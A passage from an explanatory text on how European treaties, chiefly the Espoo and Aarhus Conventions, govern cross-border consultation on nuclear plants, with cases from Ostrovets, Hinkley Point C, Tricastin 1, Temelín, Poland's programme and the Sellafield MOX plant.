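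The Convention has no fixed timetable like the 180-day periods in the River Uruguay treaty, and it gives no state a veto. Its main safeguard is that all these steps come before the permit.

A state that has received no notice but believes it may be affected can demand enough information to discuss the likely impact. If the two states disagree about whether a significant impact is likely, either can refer the question to an inquiry commission. Each state appoints one expert, and those two choose a third as president. The commission has two months to give its opinion and can extend this by two more. The first inquiry concerned Ukraine's Bystroe canal in the Danube delta.

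### How the parties check compliance

The Implementation Committee has eight members, each nominated by a different party. A state can bring a complaint against another state or report its own difficulties. The Committee can also open a case itself, often after a tip from an environmental group. To do so, it needs a "profound suspicion of non-compliance". Members generally stay away from discussions of cases involving the country that nominated them.

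The Committee sends its findings to the Meeting of the Parties, where governments decide whether to endorse them. The Meeting can declare a breach, ask for specific steps and keep the case under review, but it cannot fine a state or stop a project. Governments try to decide by consensus and vote only as a last resort, so political objections can still obstruct a well-supported finding.

EU members strongly influence the outcome because they hold 27 of the 44 states' votes. They usually try to agree on a common position first, but a few reluctant members can block it. Bankwatch, a network of environmental groups in central and eastern Europe, blamed the EU's reluctance to endorse findings about reactors on pressure from its nuclear states. It also complained that EU governments spent much of one Meeting of the Parties in closed coordination meetings.

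Follow-up is often slow. The Committee began examining Belarus's law on environmental assessment in 2017 and sent Belarus a list of deficiencies in January 2019. By 2022 the Convention's secretariat had spent ten years helping Belarus improve its legislation, with EU funding. According to UNECE, the Committee found in January 2023 that draft amendments still conflicted with the Convention, and it opened a formal case that May.

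### Ostrovets: a plant near Vilnius

Belarus's first nuclear power station stands near Ostrovets, less than 50 kilometres from Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania. It draws cooling water from the river Lithuanians call the Neris, which flows on through Vilnius. Belarus considered two other sites, in the east of the country, before naming Ostrovets its preferred site in December 2008. Belarus notified Lithuania and sent it an assessment, but the two governments disagreed about whether this was a genuine consultation.

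Lithuania complained to the Committee in June 2011. It said that Belarus had settled on the site too early, had not properly compared it with the alternatives, and had left many Lithuanian questions unanswered. Belarus maintained that the ground at the other two sites was less stable.

Unstable ground would be a good reason to reject a reactor site, but the Convention required Belarus to do more than announce its conclusion. Belarus had to explain its comparison of the sites in its EIA documents, so that Lithuania could test it before Belarus made its decision. Lithuanian geologists might then have questioned the data, or asked whether engineers could stabilize the ground at one of the eastern sites.

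The Committee found Belarus in breach in 2013, and the Meeting of the Parties endorsed its findings in June 2014. By then builders had poured the first concrete, in November 2013. In February 2019, at an extra session in Geneva, the parties decided that Belarus had still not adequately justified choosing Ostrovets over the other sites. The Belarusian delegation had warned them beforehand against using the Convention for political ends, according to *Belarus urges to prevent political manipulation of Espoo Convention instruments*, a report by the state news agency BelTA. Afterwards the country's environment ministry argued that the decision had damaged the treaty's credibility (BelTA, *The decision of Geneva Meeting undermined the credibility of the Espoo Convention*, 2019).

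By then a better comparison of sites could hardly change anything, because the first reactor was nearing completion. Belarus connected it to the grid in November 2020 and the second in May 2023. Both are Russian-designed reactors of about 1,200 megawatts. In December 2023 the parties again adopted a decision on Belarus's failure to comply, and another on its national law, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Environment's *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations*.

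Lithuania now wants to stop the site from expanding. In March 2026 it set out its concerns to other EU governments in a note that the Council of the EU published as *Environmental and safety implications of the Belarusian Nuclear Power Plant in Ostrovets* (2026). Belarusian officials had spoken in 2025 of a possible third reactor, and questions that Lithuania's nuclear regulator sent that May remained unanswered.

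Belarus notified Lithuania at the end of 2025 about a planned store for radioactive waste. The documents named three possible locations, and Lithuania sent 27 comments. Lithuania also cited media reports from August 2025 that Belarus might already prefer the location nearest Vilnius and had begun related work. Lithuania is a party to the dispute, and press reports are weak evidence of what Belarus has decided. If the reports are right, Belarus repeated the mistake it made with the power station by asking for comments on a choice it had already made.

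### Hinkley Point C: is a very unlikely accident "likely"?

The United Kingdom sent no notices about Hinkley Point C, a plant with two large reactors on the Somerset coast in south-west England. It approved the plant in March 2013. The government reasoned that British regulators would license only a design in which a severe accident was extremely improbable. It concluded that significant effects in other countries were therefore not "likely" and that it had no duty to notify them.

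An Taisce, Ireland's national trust, challenged the approval of Hinkley Point C in the English courts. The site is about 240 kilometres from the Irish coast. An Taisce argued that an effect is "likely" unless objective evidence excludes it. The Court of Appeal rejected this in 2014, holding that there must be a real risk and that ministers could rely on the nuclear regulators to keep the chance of an accident very low.

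The Implementation Committee had meanwhile opened its own case, after a German member of parliament and an Irish environmental group sent it information. In 2016 it found that the United Kingdom had breached the duty to notify. The Committee agreed that a severe accident was unlikely, but said that an accident beyond what the plant was designed to withstand could still do significant harm in other countries. The United Kingdom could not rule out such harm, so it should have notified the states that might be affected.

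A hypothetical example shows how far apart the two approaches are. Suppose each of two reactors has a one-in-a-million chance of a major release each year. Over 60 years, the chance of a major release from at least one of them would be about 1 in 8,300. Nobody would normally call that likely, but few governments would call it impossible, and a release might force another country to restrict farming or move people.

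The Convention's wording gives both sides some support. It limits the duty to activities "likely" to cause a significant impact, which favours the British view. But it also requires the state of origin to notify any party that it considers "may" be affected, and its list of activities includes nuclear power stations whatever the chance of an accident. If a low probability were enough to avoid the duty, a modern reactor might never require notice, because every government says its reactors are safe. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles are clearer because they expressly cover a low probability of disastrous harm.

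The Committee's test has its own weakness. Nobody can exclude every combination of accident and weather, so the test, read literally, could require a state to notify countries across a whole continent about a single reactor. But sending a notice costs little compared with building a reactor, and a distant government can decline to take part. The test would be much harder to defend if it determined which projects to forbid rather than whom to inform.

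In 2017 the Committee suggested that the United Kingdom consider pausing work while it found out whether other states still wanted to be notified. The British government asked them and gave interested states information and a chance to comment, but construction continued. At their meeting in Minsk that June, the parties could not agree on the compliance decisions, including the one on Hinkley Point C, and postponed them to the 2019 session in Geneva. By 2023 the Committee was following up earlier decisions on Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus and Ukraine, but none on the United Kingdom.

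### When an old reactor counts as a new activity

Ostrovets and Hinkley Point C were new plants, so the Convention clearly applied to them. Most reactors in Europe, however, began operating before their governments joined the Convention. When such a reactor reaches the end of its planned life, its government may let it run for another ten or twenty years. Although the plant looks much the same, the extension exposes neighbouring countries to years of further risk that nobody has assessed with them.

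The first major case involved two Soviet-built reactors at Rivne in north-western Ukraine, which began operating around 1980. In December 2010 Ukraine extended their 30-year operating period by 20 years without a transboundary EIA. A Ukrainian environmental group reported this to the Committee, which found in 2014 that running the reactors beyond their original licence was a proposed activity covered by the Convention. Bankwatch reports that the Meeting of the Parties refused to endorse the finding that year. The question remained unresolved, and in 2017 the parties set up a working group on it, according to the record of Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2019).

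The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the issue in July 2019, in case C-411/17. Belgium had passed a law in 2003 to close its reactors after 40 years, and Doel 1, close to the Dutch border, stopped producing electricity in February 2015. A few months later, a new law allowed it to restart and gave it and its twin, Doel 2, about ten more years. The operator planned to spend about €700 million on upgrades, including modernizing the domes, renewing the pools for spent fuel and improving flood protection. Two environmental groups challenged the new law because Belgium had not carried out an EIA.

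The Court decided the case under the EU directive on EIAs, which puts the Espoo duties into EU law. The directive applies to a "project", meaning works or other physical changes to a site, so renewing a permit without any works does not require an assessment. The Court treated Belgium's law and the upgrades as a single project, even though the law did not itself order any construction, because the Belgian parliament knew that the reactors could not run for another decade without the upgrades. It held that a ten-year extension with major renovation carried environmental risks comparable to those of first starting the plant. Belgium should therefore have assessed the project, and consulted the Netherlands, before passing the law.

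The Court allowed an exception for an urgent threat to a country's electricity supply, but even then the state must consult its neighbours. It also let the Belgian courts keep an unlawful extension in force for as long as strictly necessary to avoid a genuine and serious threat of power cuts. Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled the law in March 2020 but left it in effect until the end of 2022 so that the government could carry out the assessment, and the reactors kept running in the meantime. An affected state still gains more from such a ruling than from a declaration under the Espoo Convention, because a judge can annul the decision and set a deadline.

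In December 2020 the Espoo parties adopted non-binding guidance on when the Convention applies to reactor lifetime extensions. It takes what UNECE calls a pragmatic approach, under which a reactor can have a "lifetime" even if no law or licence states one. The guidance gives a non-exhaustive list of typical situations, including a special safety review near the end of a reactor's established lifetime, if the authorities use it to decide whether the reactor should keep operating.

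The Committee then asks whether the decision extends the reactor's life. Routine maintenance normally would not, since it does not determine how long the plant will run. If the decision does extend the reactor's life, the Committee asks whether the extension is itself an activity under the Convention or a major change to one, considering factors such as the scale of the works and whether an authority had to approve them. Finally, it asks whether another country could suffer significant harm.

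A case from the Netherlands shows that an extension does not always lead to a finding of non-compliance. Dutch decisions between 2010 and 2013 allowed the Borssele reactor to run until the end of 2033. The Committee considered this a lifetime extension and said that the necessary modifications required EIAs. The Netherlands had informed the Belgian region of Flanders and told Germany about the procedure at a bilateral meeting, but had not formally notified the national authorities of Belgium or Germany. The Committee closed the case because the facts did not raise a profound suspicion about notification. It also welcomed the Netherlands' recent decision to consult ten potentially affected parties about running Borssele beyond 2033.

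Ukraine later began a transboundary procedure for Rivne. In August 2023 Austria told Ukraine that it considered the consultations unfinished because it had not received the final decision. The Committee welcomed Ukraine's progress but regretted that Ukraine had not met all the requirements.

### France's 900-megawatt reactors

Thirty-two French reactors of the 900-megawatt class, at eight power stations, were due to pass 40 years of operation. French operating licences have no end date, but the nuclear regulator reviews each reactor every ten years and sets conditions for the next decade. France argued that its law had no concept of a design life or a lifetime extension, so a fourth review was another stage of normal supervision.

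Italy disagreed and asked to be consulted. It suggested that France could include the consultation in its regulator's existing procedure or in an Espoo assessment. Italy's Practice found no French reply on record (*The lifetime extension of French nuclear power plants*, 2022). The dispute came to centre on Tricastin 1, a reactor in the Rhône valley.

| Date | Step in the Tricastin 1 dispute |
|---|---|
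| 14 January 2021 | Italy tells France that it may be affected and asks to take part |
| 23 February 2021 | The French regulator sets general conditions for running 900-megawatt reactors beyond 40 years |
| 29 June and 7 July 2023 | The regulator sets requirements for Tricastin 1 and authorizes the modifications |
| August–September 2023 | The Committee decides to open a case |
| November 2025 | The Committee finds France in breach |
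| 1–4 December 2026 | The parties meet in Geneva, with the finding due for confirmation |

In 2023 the Committee examined the content of the regulator's decision and gave little weight to its label under French law. The regulator had written that the fourth review was especially important because the designers had assumed a service life of 40 years. Operating for longer meant updating the design studies or replacing equipment. The Committee considered this review more important than the earlier ones because it was the basis for operating beyond the 40 years originally assumed.

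The scale of the work also suggested a major change. The operator, Électricité de France, estimated an average cost of €235 million per reactor, or about €7.5 billion if that average held for all 32. The upgrades were meant to help the reactors withstand more severe hazards and to reduce the risk of a meltdown and of molten fuel breaking through the bottom of the containment building. The regulator expected "very significant" safety improvements, and its July 2023 decision expressly authorized the operator to modify the plant noticeably.

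France could fairly object that this penalizes safety. The modifications are meant to make an accident less likely and less harmful, and if large upgrades count as a major change, an operator that does less is less likely to need an assessment. France told the Committee that the modifications would have no transboundary impact. But the upgrades also made it possible to run the reactor for another decade, and Italy wanted to discuss the risk of an accident during those years, which the improvements do not remove. Like the British government with Hinkley Point C, France had decided for itself that there was nothing to discuss, and it did not mention Italy's request in its letter to the Committee.

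The Committee concluded that there was a profound suspicion of non-compliance with the duties to assess, to notify and to respond to Italy. It invited France to a hearing in June 2024. In November 2025 it found that France had broken the Convention, according to Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025), a page from a network of groups critical of nuclear power.

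France has since begun to involve other countries in reviews of its remaining reactors. It notified them of the fourth review of Chinon B1 and later did the same for Tricastin 3 and 4, according to Austria's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt. The agency says Austria is taking part in the Tricastin procedure because it cannot rule out significant effects from an accident. By June 2026 France had submitted six reactors to an EIA, but Joint Project complains in *France conducts EIA for lifetime extension of 900 MW reactor fleet* (2026) that none of the assessments considered alternatives.

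If accurate, that criticism is important, because the obvious alternative to extending a reactor's life is to close it and get the electricity elsewhere or use less. An assessment that leaves out this alternative can still lead to better safety equipment, but it cannot show whether the country needs to keep taking the risk. France could answer that one reactor's safety review is a poor place to decide national energy policy. It would then need to examine the question at an earlier stage and let its neighbours comment then.

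### The December 2026 meeting

The Tricastin finding was due before the Meeting of the Parties in Geneva from 1 to 4 December 2026. In a statement carried by nuclear-news' *Espoo Convention under pressure* (2026), groups from Germany, Switzerland and Luxembourg warned that France intended to block it. They counted 13 other French extensions that the Committee considered inconsistent with the rules, and mentioned complaints about Switzerland's Leibstadt plant and two plants in Ukraine. Janzing (2026) reports in *Französisches AKW Tricastin-1* that opponents of nuclear power see Tricastin 1 as a precedent, since dozens more European reactors are approaching the same stage.

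The parties had struggled to agree at the previous Meeting. They could not formally close their December 2023 session and had to resume it a year later. When they did, the EU told them that its members had no common position on the decisions under the Convention and would vote individually, as the Council of the EU's *Espoo Convention* (2024) records.

A case against Poland put the EU in an awkward position before the 2026 meeting. In 2023 Belarus complained that Poland had built a border barrier through the Białowieża Forest, a protected site that the two countries share, without following the Convention. Poland relied on an exception for national security. In June 2026 the EU restated its full support for Poland and for that exception, despite the Committee's findings on Polish compliance. There is a reasonable case for treating a border defence differently from a power station, but Belarus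 can now point out that the EU wants it to respect the Committee's findings on Ostrovets while resisting the Committee's conclusions about an EU member.

By 5 December, the day after the meeting ended, news outlets had not widely reported what the parties had decided about Tricastin 1. If the parties endorsed the finding, other governments would find it much harder to argue that a licence without an end date keeps an extension outside the Convention. Otherwise, the finding remains the opinion of an eight-member committee. In either case, Tricastin 1's continued operation had been authorized more than three years before the meeting.

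## Foreign citizens and early plans: the Temelín and Polish nuclear consultations

The disputes over Ostrovets, Hinkley Point C and Tricastin were largely between governments. But people living downwind of a reactor cannot always rely on their own government to object, since it may favour nuclear power or want to avoid a quarrel. European treaties therefore give some rights directly to people abroad. They also require assessment earlier, when a government is still deciding whether to build nuclear power stations and has not chosen a site.

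### Rights for people across the border

Article 2(6) of the Espoo Convention requires the state of origin to give the public in the affected state an opportunity to take part that is "equivalent" to its own public's. The two governments share the practical work of informing people abroad and passing on their comments. Equivalence is a relative standard, so if the state of origin gives its own citizens two weeks to read a long technical report, the rule does not entitle foreigners to three. An identical procedure may also be of little use to people who cannot read the language or do not know the newspaper that printed the notice.

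The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention contain two similar rules. Article 13 requires both the state of origin and the affected state to inform the people likely to be affected about the activity, the risk and the possible harm, and to find out their views. It sets no deadline and does not oblige anyone to answer the comments. Unless the states concerned have agreed otherwise, Article 15 forbids a state to discriminate by nationality, residence or place of injury when people at risk seek protection or redress through its courts or other procedures. Article 15 only gives foreigners access to existing procedures, so they cannot use it to challenge a permit that the state's own citizens cannot challenge.

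The 1998 Aarhus Convention goes further by setting minimum standards. Its 48 parties cover most of Europe and Central Asia. Anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority must normally reply within a month, or two if the request is complex. Article 6 gives the "public concerned" the right to be notified early of activities such as nuclear power stations, to inspect the relevant documents free of charge, and to have enough time to prepare. The public can comment while all options are still open, and the authority must take due account of the comments and publish its reasons. Article 9 lets members of the public concerned challenge the decision in court if they have a sufficient interest or, in some countries, if the decision impairs their rights.

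Article 3(9) extends these rights to people regardless of their citizenship, nationality or domicile. Individuals and environmental groups can also complain to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee, a body of independent experts, but they have no such right under the Espoo Convention. Two German complaints to the Aarhus Committee, about reactors in the Czech Republic and Britain, have largely defined a state's duties to the public in other countries.

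### Temelín: who has to tell the Germans?

The Czech company ČEZ planned to add two reactors to its power station at Temelín in South Bohemia. The Czech government treated the project as having possible effects abroad and carried out an Espoo procedure. In March 2012 the Czech Ministry of the Environment (2012) sent out a complete German translation of the expert report on the project's environmental effects. That May a Czech delegation attended a public discussion in Vienna. Umweltbundesamt's programme for the event, *Nuclear Power Plant Temelín, Units 3 & 4* (2012), scheduled three rounds of questions and answers between mid-afternoon and ten at night.

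Brigitte Artmann nevertheless complained to the Aarhus Committee that people in Germany had not had an equal and effective chance to take part. The Committee adopted its findings in 2016. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) sets out the Committee's reasoning on each point.

The Committee held that the state of origin is finally responsible for notifying the foreign public, even where an Espoo procedure gives the affected state some of the work. The state of origin can notify people itself or make the necessary efforts to ensure that the other government has done so effectively. Sending the documents to a foreign ministry is not enough. This is sensible because only the state of origin controls the timetable and takes the decision, though it cannot make a reluctant neighbour publish anything.

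Czech law required authorities to notify only people in municipalities within the Temelín plant's emergency planning zone, a radius of 13 kilometres, which does not reach Germany. The Committee described nuclear power stations as "ultrahazardous" activities that are always of wide public concern. It said that everyone who could be concerned, including people abroad, must have a reasonable chance to learn about the project and how to take part. A notice on the ministry's website was not enough, because nobody can be expected to keep checking it for relevant projects. The Committee found a breach because Czech law did not clearly require authorities to choose methods of notice that suited the project.

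The Committee also criticized the Czech public hearing, which lasted 17 hours and ended at three in the morning. People who had to wait more than a full working day for their turn could not take part effectively, and the officials might be too tired to take proper account of what they heard. Authorities had told the public little beyond the time and place. The Committee thought foreigners in particular needed to know the format beforehand, because they might not know how Czech hearings work.

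Other parts of the complaint were less successful. The Committee accepted a limit of three questions or comments per turn. It found no rule requiring the state of origin to hold a formal hearing in the affected state, or to plan a consultation around other countries' holidays. Its general test for discrimination was whether people in Germany had been treated less favourably than people in the Czech Republic. That test alone would not have dealt with the overnight hearing, which was equally exhausting for Czechs. The minimum standards in Article 6 were therefore more useful to the German public than the requirement of equal treatment.

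### Hinkley Point C: no notice at all

The problem was simpler with Hinkley Point C, because Britain approved the plant without having begun an Espoo procedure with Germany. Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a German Green politician, complained in 2013 that people in Germany had had no chance to take part in the decision.

The Aarhus Committee gave less weight to Britain's argument that a severe accident was not "likely". Its main question was who belonged to the "public concerned", and it considered how serious the effects of an accident could be, even if the risk was very small. In June 2017 it found that Britain had failed to ensure that the public concerned in Germany had a reasonable chance to learn about the project. As in the Temelín case, it also found a fault in the law, which did not clearly require authorities to choose suitable ways of notifying people abroad.

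The Committee added that an authority must identify the public concerned before it can notify them effectively. It praised Britain's Planning Act 2008 for letting people register as interested in a project. But registration helps only people who already know about the project, so it could not replace notice to people in Germany.

Artmann had also complained about Germany's conduct over Hinkley Point C. The Committee rejected the claim that Germany had duties under Article 6, since British authorities would take the decision and there was no joint procedure in which German authorities had tasks. Without such a procedure, the state of origin alone is responsible for involving the foreign public. But the Committee said that when a government receives a formal notice and is deciding whether to take part, known public interest at home is relevant, even if nobody has made a clear request. Citizens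 can cite this statement against a government that would prefer to ignore a notice, but it gives them no right to make the government respond.

The finding came after construction had started. Kotting-Uhl wanted work to stop until people in neighbouring countries could take part, but according to a press report reprinted in The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*, the ruling was very unlikely to affect the project. In a letter to Germany that July, the UK government (2017) offered environmental information about the plant, some of it newer than the 2013 approval, which Germans could no longer influence. It still denied breaching the Espoo Convention.

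The Aarhus parties endorsed the finding on Hinkley Point C, whereas the Espoo parties had postponed a decision on theirs. Schneider and Andrusevych regard endorsed findings as binding on all the parties, which may be too strong, because Article 15 of the Aarhus Convention provides for "non-judicial and consultative" compliance arrangements. But endorsement makes it harder for a government to dismiss the Committee's interpretation as the opinion of a few experts.

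### Translation and the weight of comments

Translating a full assessment into every language spoken in the affected area could be slow and costly. The Aarhus Committee has therefore not read the ban on discrimination as a general duty to translate. An authority that already has a translation must release it on request, and it must apply any criteria for translations in national law without discrimination.

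The Committee applied this approach to the Ostrovets plant in Belarus. Lithuania complained about the quality of the Lithuanian translation of the environmental impact assessment report. The Committee regretted that the two governments had not agreed beforehand on who would translate at least the main documents. It found no breach, noting that full versions existed in English and Russian and that 63 per cent of people in Lithuania spoke Russian, according to the 2011 census. The census figure is a rough measure of access, since someone who can hold a conversation in Russian may not be able to follow a chapter on reactor safety. The Committee was stricter about the notice of a public hearing, which the media should carry in both the foreign public's language and that of the state of origin. A short notice costs little to translate, and people who do not understand it will not ask for the report.

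The authority must seriously consider all comments but does not have to accept them, and a local community does not have the final say. The Committee has also ruled that no one's comments may "count less" than others', which should protect foreigners from officials who think that only taxpayers or voters matter. Comments are admissible even without reasons or evidence.

The authority must also explain clearly how it dealt with the substance of the comments and why it rejected any part of them. It may group similar comments in a table, so a government can answer thousands of identical letters together, but it cannot disregard them because they are identical. The authority must do this work itself. In a case about a power line between Lithuania and Poland, the Committee found it incompatible with the Convention for the developer's consultant to write the evaluation on the authority's behalf.

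The power line case also shows that governments can cooperate with each other and still breach their duties to the people who will live beside the line. Before public participation had ended, Lithuania and Poland had in practice limited the possible border crossing points in their own talks. The Committee held that the public therefore could not take part while all options for the crossing point were open.

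### The 2025 dispute over the Committee

People in other countries cannot vote out the government that approves a reactor, so an independent committee matters more to them than to that government's own citizens. In November 2025, the committee's independence was openly disputed at the Aarhus parties' four-yearly meeting, held in Geneva.

The immediate cause was a 2017 complaint about Britain's legislation on leaving the EU. The Committee adopted its findings only in October 2025. It criticized Britain for failing to ensure that the public is routinely consulted on draft environmental legislation, according to Solicitors Journal's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*. Environmental Law Foundation's *Standoff in Geneva threatens Access to Environmental Justice* reports that Britain had said before the meeting that it would refuse to endorse the findings.

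In a draft position paper, the Council of the EU proposed that the parties might postpone decisions on certain findings, depending on how late the findings arrived. Langrand (2025) reports that the Committee's chair threatened to resign if the parties elected the EU's nominee, and that Switzerland and Norway warned against attempts by the EU and Britain to reshape the oversight bodies. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg thought both the Committee and the Convention's rapid response mechanism for environmental defenders were under threat.

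The argument about timing has some merit, because a government that receives findings a few weeks before a meeting has little time to consult its ministries, and the EU needs longer still. A fixed cut-off date for all cases would solve this without affecting the Committee's independence. Letting governments choose which findings to delay would be much worse, because they could put off the most embarrassing ones for four years. The parties have so far taken decisions by consensus (Council of the EU, 2025), which adds to the risk because a state can hold up a finding against itself by objecting to it.

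According to Schneider and Andrusevych, the finding on Britain was the only one that the parties had not endorsed by July 2026. The Committee's earlier findings on Temelín and Hinkley Point C were unaffected. But the parties may also decline to endorse a future finding in favour of someone who complains about a reactor in another country.

### The Kyiv Protocol: assessing the plan before the project

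Governments often decide how much nuclear power they want and roughly where to put it before a company applies to build a power station. A *strategic environmental assessment* (SEA) examines a plan or programme before anyone chooses the individual projects. The parties to the Espoo Convention adopted a Protocol on SEA in Kyiv in May 2003, and it took effect in 2010. EU members must also follow a similar 2001 directive.

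The main trigger has three parts. A public authority must be preparing an official plan or programme that national rules require. The plan must concern one of the listed fields, such as energy, transport, waste or land use. It must also set the framework for future permits for projects that need an environmental impact assessment. A national programme for nuclear power stations qualifies if national rules require it. For plans that set the framework for other kinds of project, the state screens them for likely significant effects. The Protocol exempts plans whose sole purpose is national defence or civil emergencies, as well as financial and budget plans.

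The authority must prepare an environmental report describing the present state of the environment, its likely development without the plan, and the plan's likely significant effects, including effects on health and on other countries. The report must also explain the choice of alternatives and any difficulties, such as missing data. It can be less detailed than an assessment of a single plant, because the detail the Protocol requires depends on the content of the plan and the stage of the decision.

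The state of origin must notify another state as early as possible before adopting the plan if it considers significant effects there likely, or if that state is likely to be significantly affected and asks to be notified. The notice includes the draft plan and the environmental report, so an affected state joins the assessment later than it would under the Espoo procedure. If the affected state wants consultations, the two governments must agree on how to inform its public and authorities and collect their opinions.

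The state of origin then takes due account of the report and the comments. When it adopts the plan, it must publish a statement explaining how it took them into account and why it chose this plan over the reasonable alternatives. As under the Espoo Convention, those consulted cannot veto the plan.

The rule for policies and legislation is much weaker. Under Article 13 of the Protocol, a state must only "endeavour to ensure" that it considers environmental concerns, and only "to the extent appropriate". It does not have to prepare a full environmental report or consult its neighbours. Governments wanted to keep control over cabinet decisions and parliamentary business. As a result, the largest decisions, such as a law that lifts a ban on nuclear power, can receive the least scrutiny, even though such a law may matter more to a neighbour than the programme that follows it.

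This difference also encourages a government to call its plan a "policy". The Aarhus Committee has dealt with a similar problem in distinguishing plans from permits, by looking at a decision's function and legal effects, not its national label. The same approach would make sense for policies and plans, but it would not help where a government has made only a broad political commitment and left all the details for later.

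### Poland's nuclear programme

Poland's government decided in January 2009 to introduce nuclear power, then drafted a programme and an environmental report. In 2011 it began consulting other countries. Germany and Austria took part, along with other states in central Europe and around the Baltic. Most of the comments from abroad came from Germany, where campaign groups collected tens of thousands of objections.

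The government adopted the programme in January 2014 and kept its central aim of building nuclear power stations despite foreign objections. This is not surprising, because it had committed itself politically to that aim two years before it consulted anyone abroad. People who opposed nuclear power in principle were therefore asking for the change it was least likely to make.

In November 2011, when the programme was only a draft and neither the site nor the reactor had been chosen, the state-controlled energy company PGE named three possible sites in northern Poland: Choczewo, Gąski and Żarnowiec. Residents of the district around Gąski voted heavily against a plant in a local referendum in February 2012. The company concentrated its later studies on the other two sites, though the vote may not have been the only reason. Local residents could hold a referendum and put pressure on Polish politicians,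 whereas people in Germany could only send comments.

The project company named Lubiatowo-Kopalino, in the Choczewo district, as its preferred site in 2021, and the government chose an American reactor, the Westinghouse AP1000, in 2022. The early consultation took place about a decade before these choices. That left plenty of time for comments to influence them, but people abroad could not comment on the actual design at the programme stage. Poland consulted other countries again, on the plant itself, before issuing its environmental decision in 2023.

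### Too early to assess, or too late to change?

Critics of early assessment can argue that a nuclear programme without a site or a reactor has no measurable effects. An Austrian expert cannot calculate how much radioactive material an accident would send to Vienna without knowing the reactor's type, safety systems and location. The government proposing the programme can offer only general assurances, and the public may reply with equally general objections, so both sides spend much effort without learning much about the risk.

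This objection is strong for technical details but much weaker for comparisons. Suppose Northland's energy plan lists two sites, one 20 kilometres from Southland's capital and the other 300 kilometres away. Southland cannot yet calculate the radiation dose from an accident at either site, but it can compare the populations nearby, the usual wind direction and the time available for an evacuation, and ask Northland to study the more distant site first. It can also question the forecasts of electricity demand on which the plan depends. These arguments will be much harder to act on by the time Northland assesses a particular plant.

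A similar issue arose at Temelín, where the environmental impact assessment left the exact reactor design to be decided later. The Aarhus Committee called this an "envelope" or "black box" approach and accepted it, provided that the public, including people in Germany, could take part effectively when the authorities considered the exact designs and their risks. The same condition would answer much of the objection to early assessment. A government can consult first on the need for a plant and its general location, and then on the technology once it has specific designs to present.

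Officials could call every objection premature at first and later treat the question as settled. The Committee has tried to prevent this. States may divide a decision into stages, each dealing only with the remaining options, but the public must be able to take part before the authorities rule out important ones. In a case about the Dutch reactor at Borssele, the government had agreed in 2006 that the plant would close at the end of 2033. When it amended the licence in 2013, it could refuse the change only on nuclear safety grounds. The Committee held that this did not leave all options open.

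The same principle can work against people abroad. In a case against Ireland, the Committee held that the public has no right to reopen options that authorities rejected earlier, provided that people could take part at that stage. A German resident may therefore ignore a vague Polish programme because it doesn't specify a reactor, then find ten years later that a detailed consultation covers the cooling system and emergency plans but not whether to build the plant.

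## The MOX plant at Sellafield: what a state may keep secret

A government can notify its neighbour, hold every required meeting and still withhold the figures on which its decision depends. Ireland challenged such withholding in a dispute over a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, on the English coast of the Irish Sea. British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), wholly owned by the British government, finished building the plant in 1996. The plant was to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which combines uranium with plutonium recovered from spent reactor fuel.

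### What Ireland wanted to know

Ireland objected that the plant would add radioactive discharges to the Irish Sea and give BNFL a reason to continue reprocessing spent fuel, which also caused discharges. It also feared accidents and terrorist attacks, both at the plant and on ships carrying nuclear material. Britain considered the risk of pollution "infinitesimally small". In 1997 the European Commission had concluded that radiation from normal operation would have a negligible effect on health in other member states. Ireland, the nearest, was 184 kilometres away.

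European radiation law also required Britain to show that the plant's benefits outweighed any harm to health. The British regulator found the environmental and safety effects "broadly neutral", so approval depended on the economic case. The regulator commissioned a report on that case from PA Consulting Group in 1997, and ministers commissioned another from Arthur D. Little in 2001. The public received both reports with figures removed.

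Ireland listed 14 categories of missing information, according to the United Nations' *Dispute Concerning Access to Information Under Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention* (2003), which contains the later arbitral award. The categories included the plant's capacity and lifespan, its expected sales, prices and contracts, the number of employees, the share of plutonium already on site, and the likely number of nuclear shipments. Ireland argued that without this information it could not judge whether the economic benefits justified the pollution.

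PA had removed anything that might help competitors or show customers how BNFL's business worked, as well as details of plutonium quantities and movements. In June 1999 ministers restored some of this material, either because the original cuts had gone too far or because the figures had become less sensitive. BNFL objected to the public version that Arthur D. Little proposed in 2001, and ministers made the final decision on what to publish. They approved the plant on 3 October 2001, after five public consultations.

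### An order to exchange information

Later that month, Ireland began an arbitration under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. BNFL planned to start the plant around 20 December, probably before the arbitrators could meet. Ireland therefore asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg, for an interim order suspending the authorization and stopping related shipments. Ireland argued that introducing plutonium into the plant would be almost irreversible. Britain replied that closing the plant later would be difficult and costly, but possible.

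ITLOS decided *The MOX Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom)* (2001) on 3 December. The judges could act only if serious harm to the sea, or damage to either state's rights, was likely before the arbitral tribunal was in place. Britain had promised that starting the plant would cause no additional sea transports of radioactive material to or from Sellafield, and that the plant would export no fuel before October 2002. The judges recorded these promises and found no urgent need to suspend the plant in the short time remaining. They did not decide whether the plant was safe or whether Britain had assessed it properly.

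However, the judges unanimously ordered a measure that Ireland had not requested. The two states had to begin consultations immediately to exchange further information about possible consequences for the Irish Sea, monitor the risks and devise measures against pollution where appropriate. The judges called cooperation a fundamental principle in preventing marine pollution and said that "prudence and caution" required it here. Each government had to report by 17 December, three days before the plant's planned start.

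The order shows that an affected state may obtain information even when it cannot show enough urgency to stop a project. But the order did not mention the business figures or give a test for what Britain could keep secret.

### The ruling on the redacted reports

Ireland had already begun a separate case in June 2001 about the missing figures, under the OSPAR Convention, a 1992 treaty protecting the north-east Atlantic. Article 9 gives anyone access to available information on the state of the sea, on activities "adversely affecting or likely to affect it", and on activities and measures introduced under the Convention. National law may allow refusals on listed grounds, including commercial confidentiality, national defence and public security.

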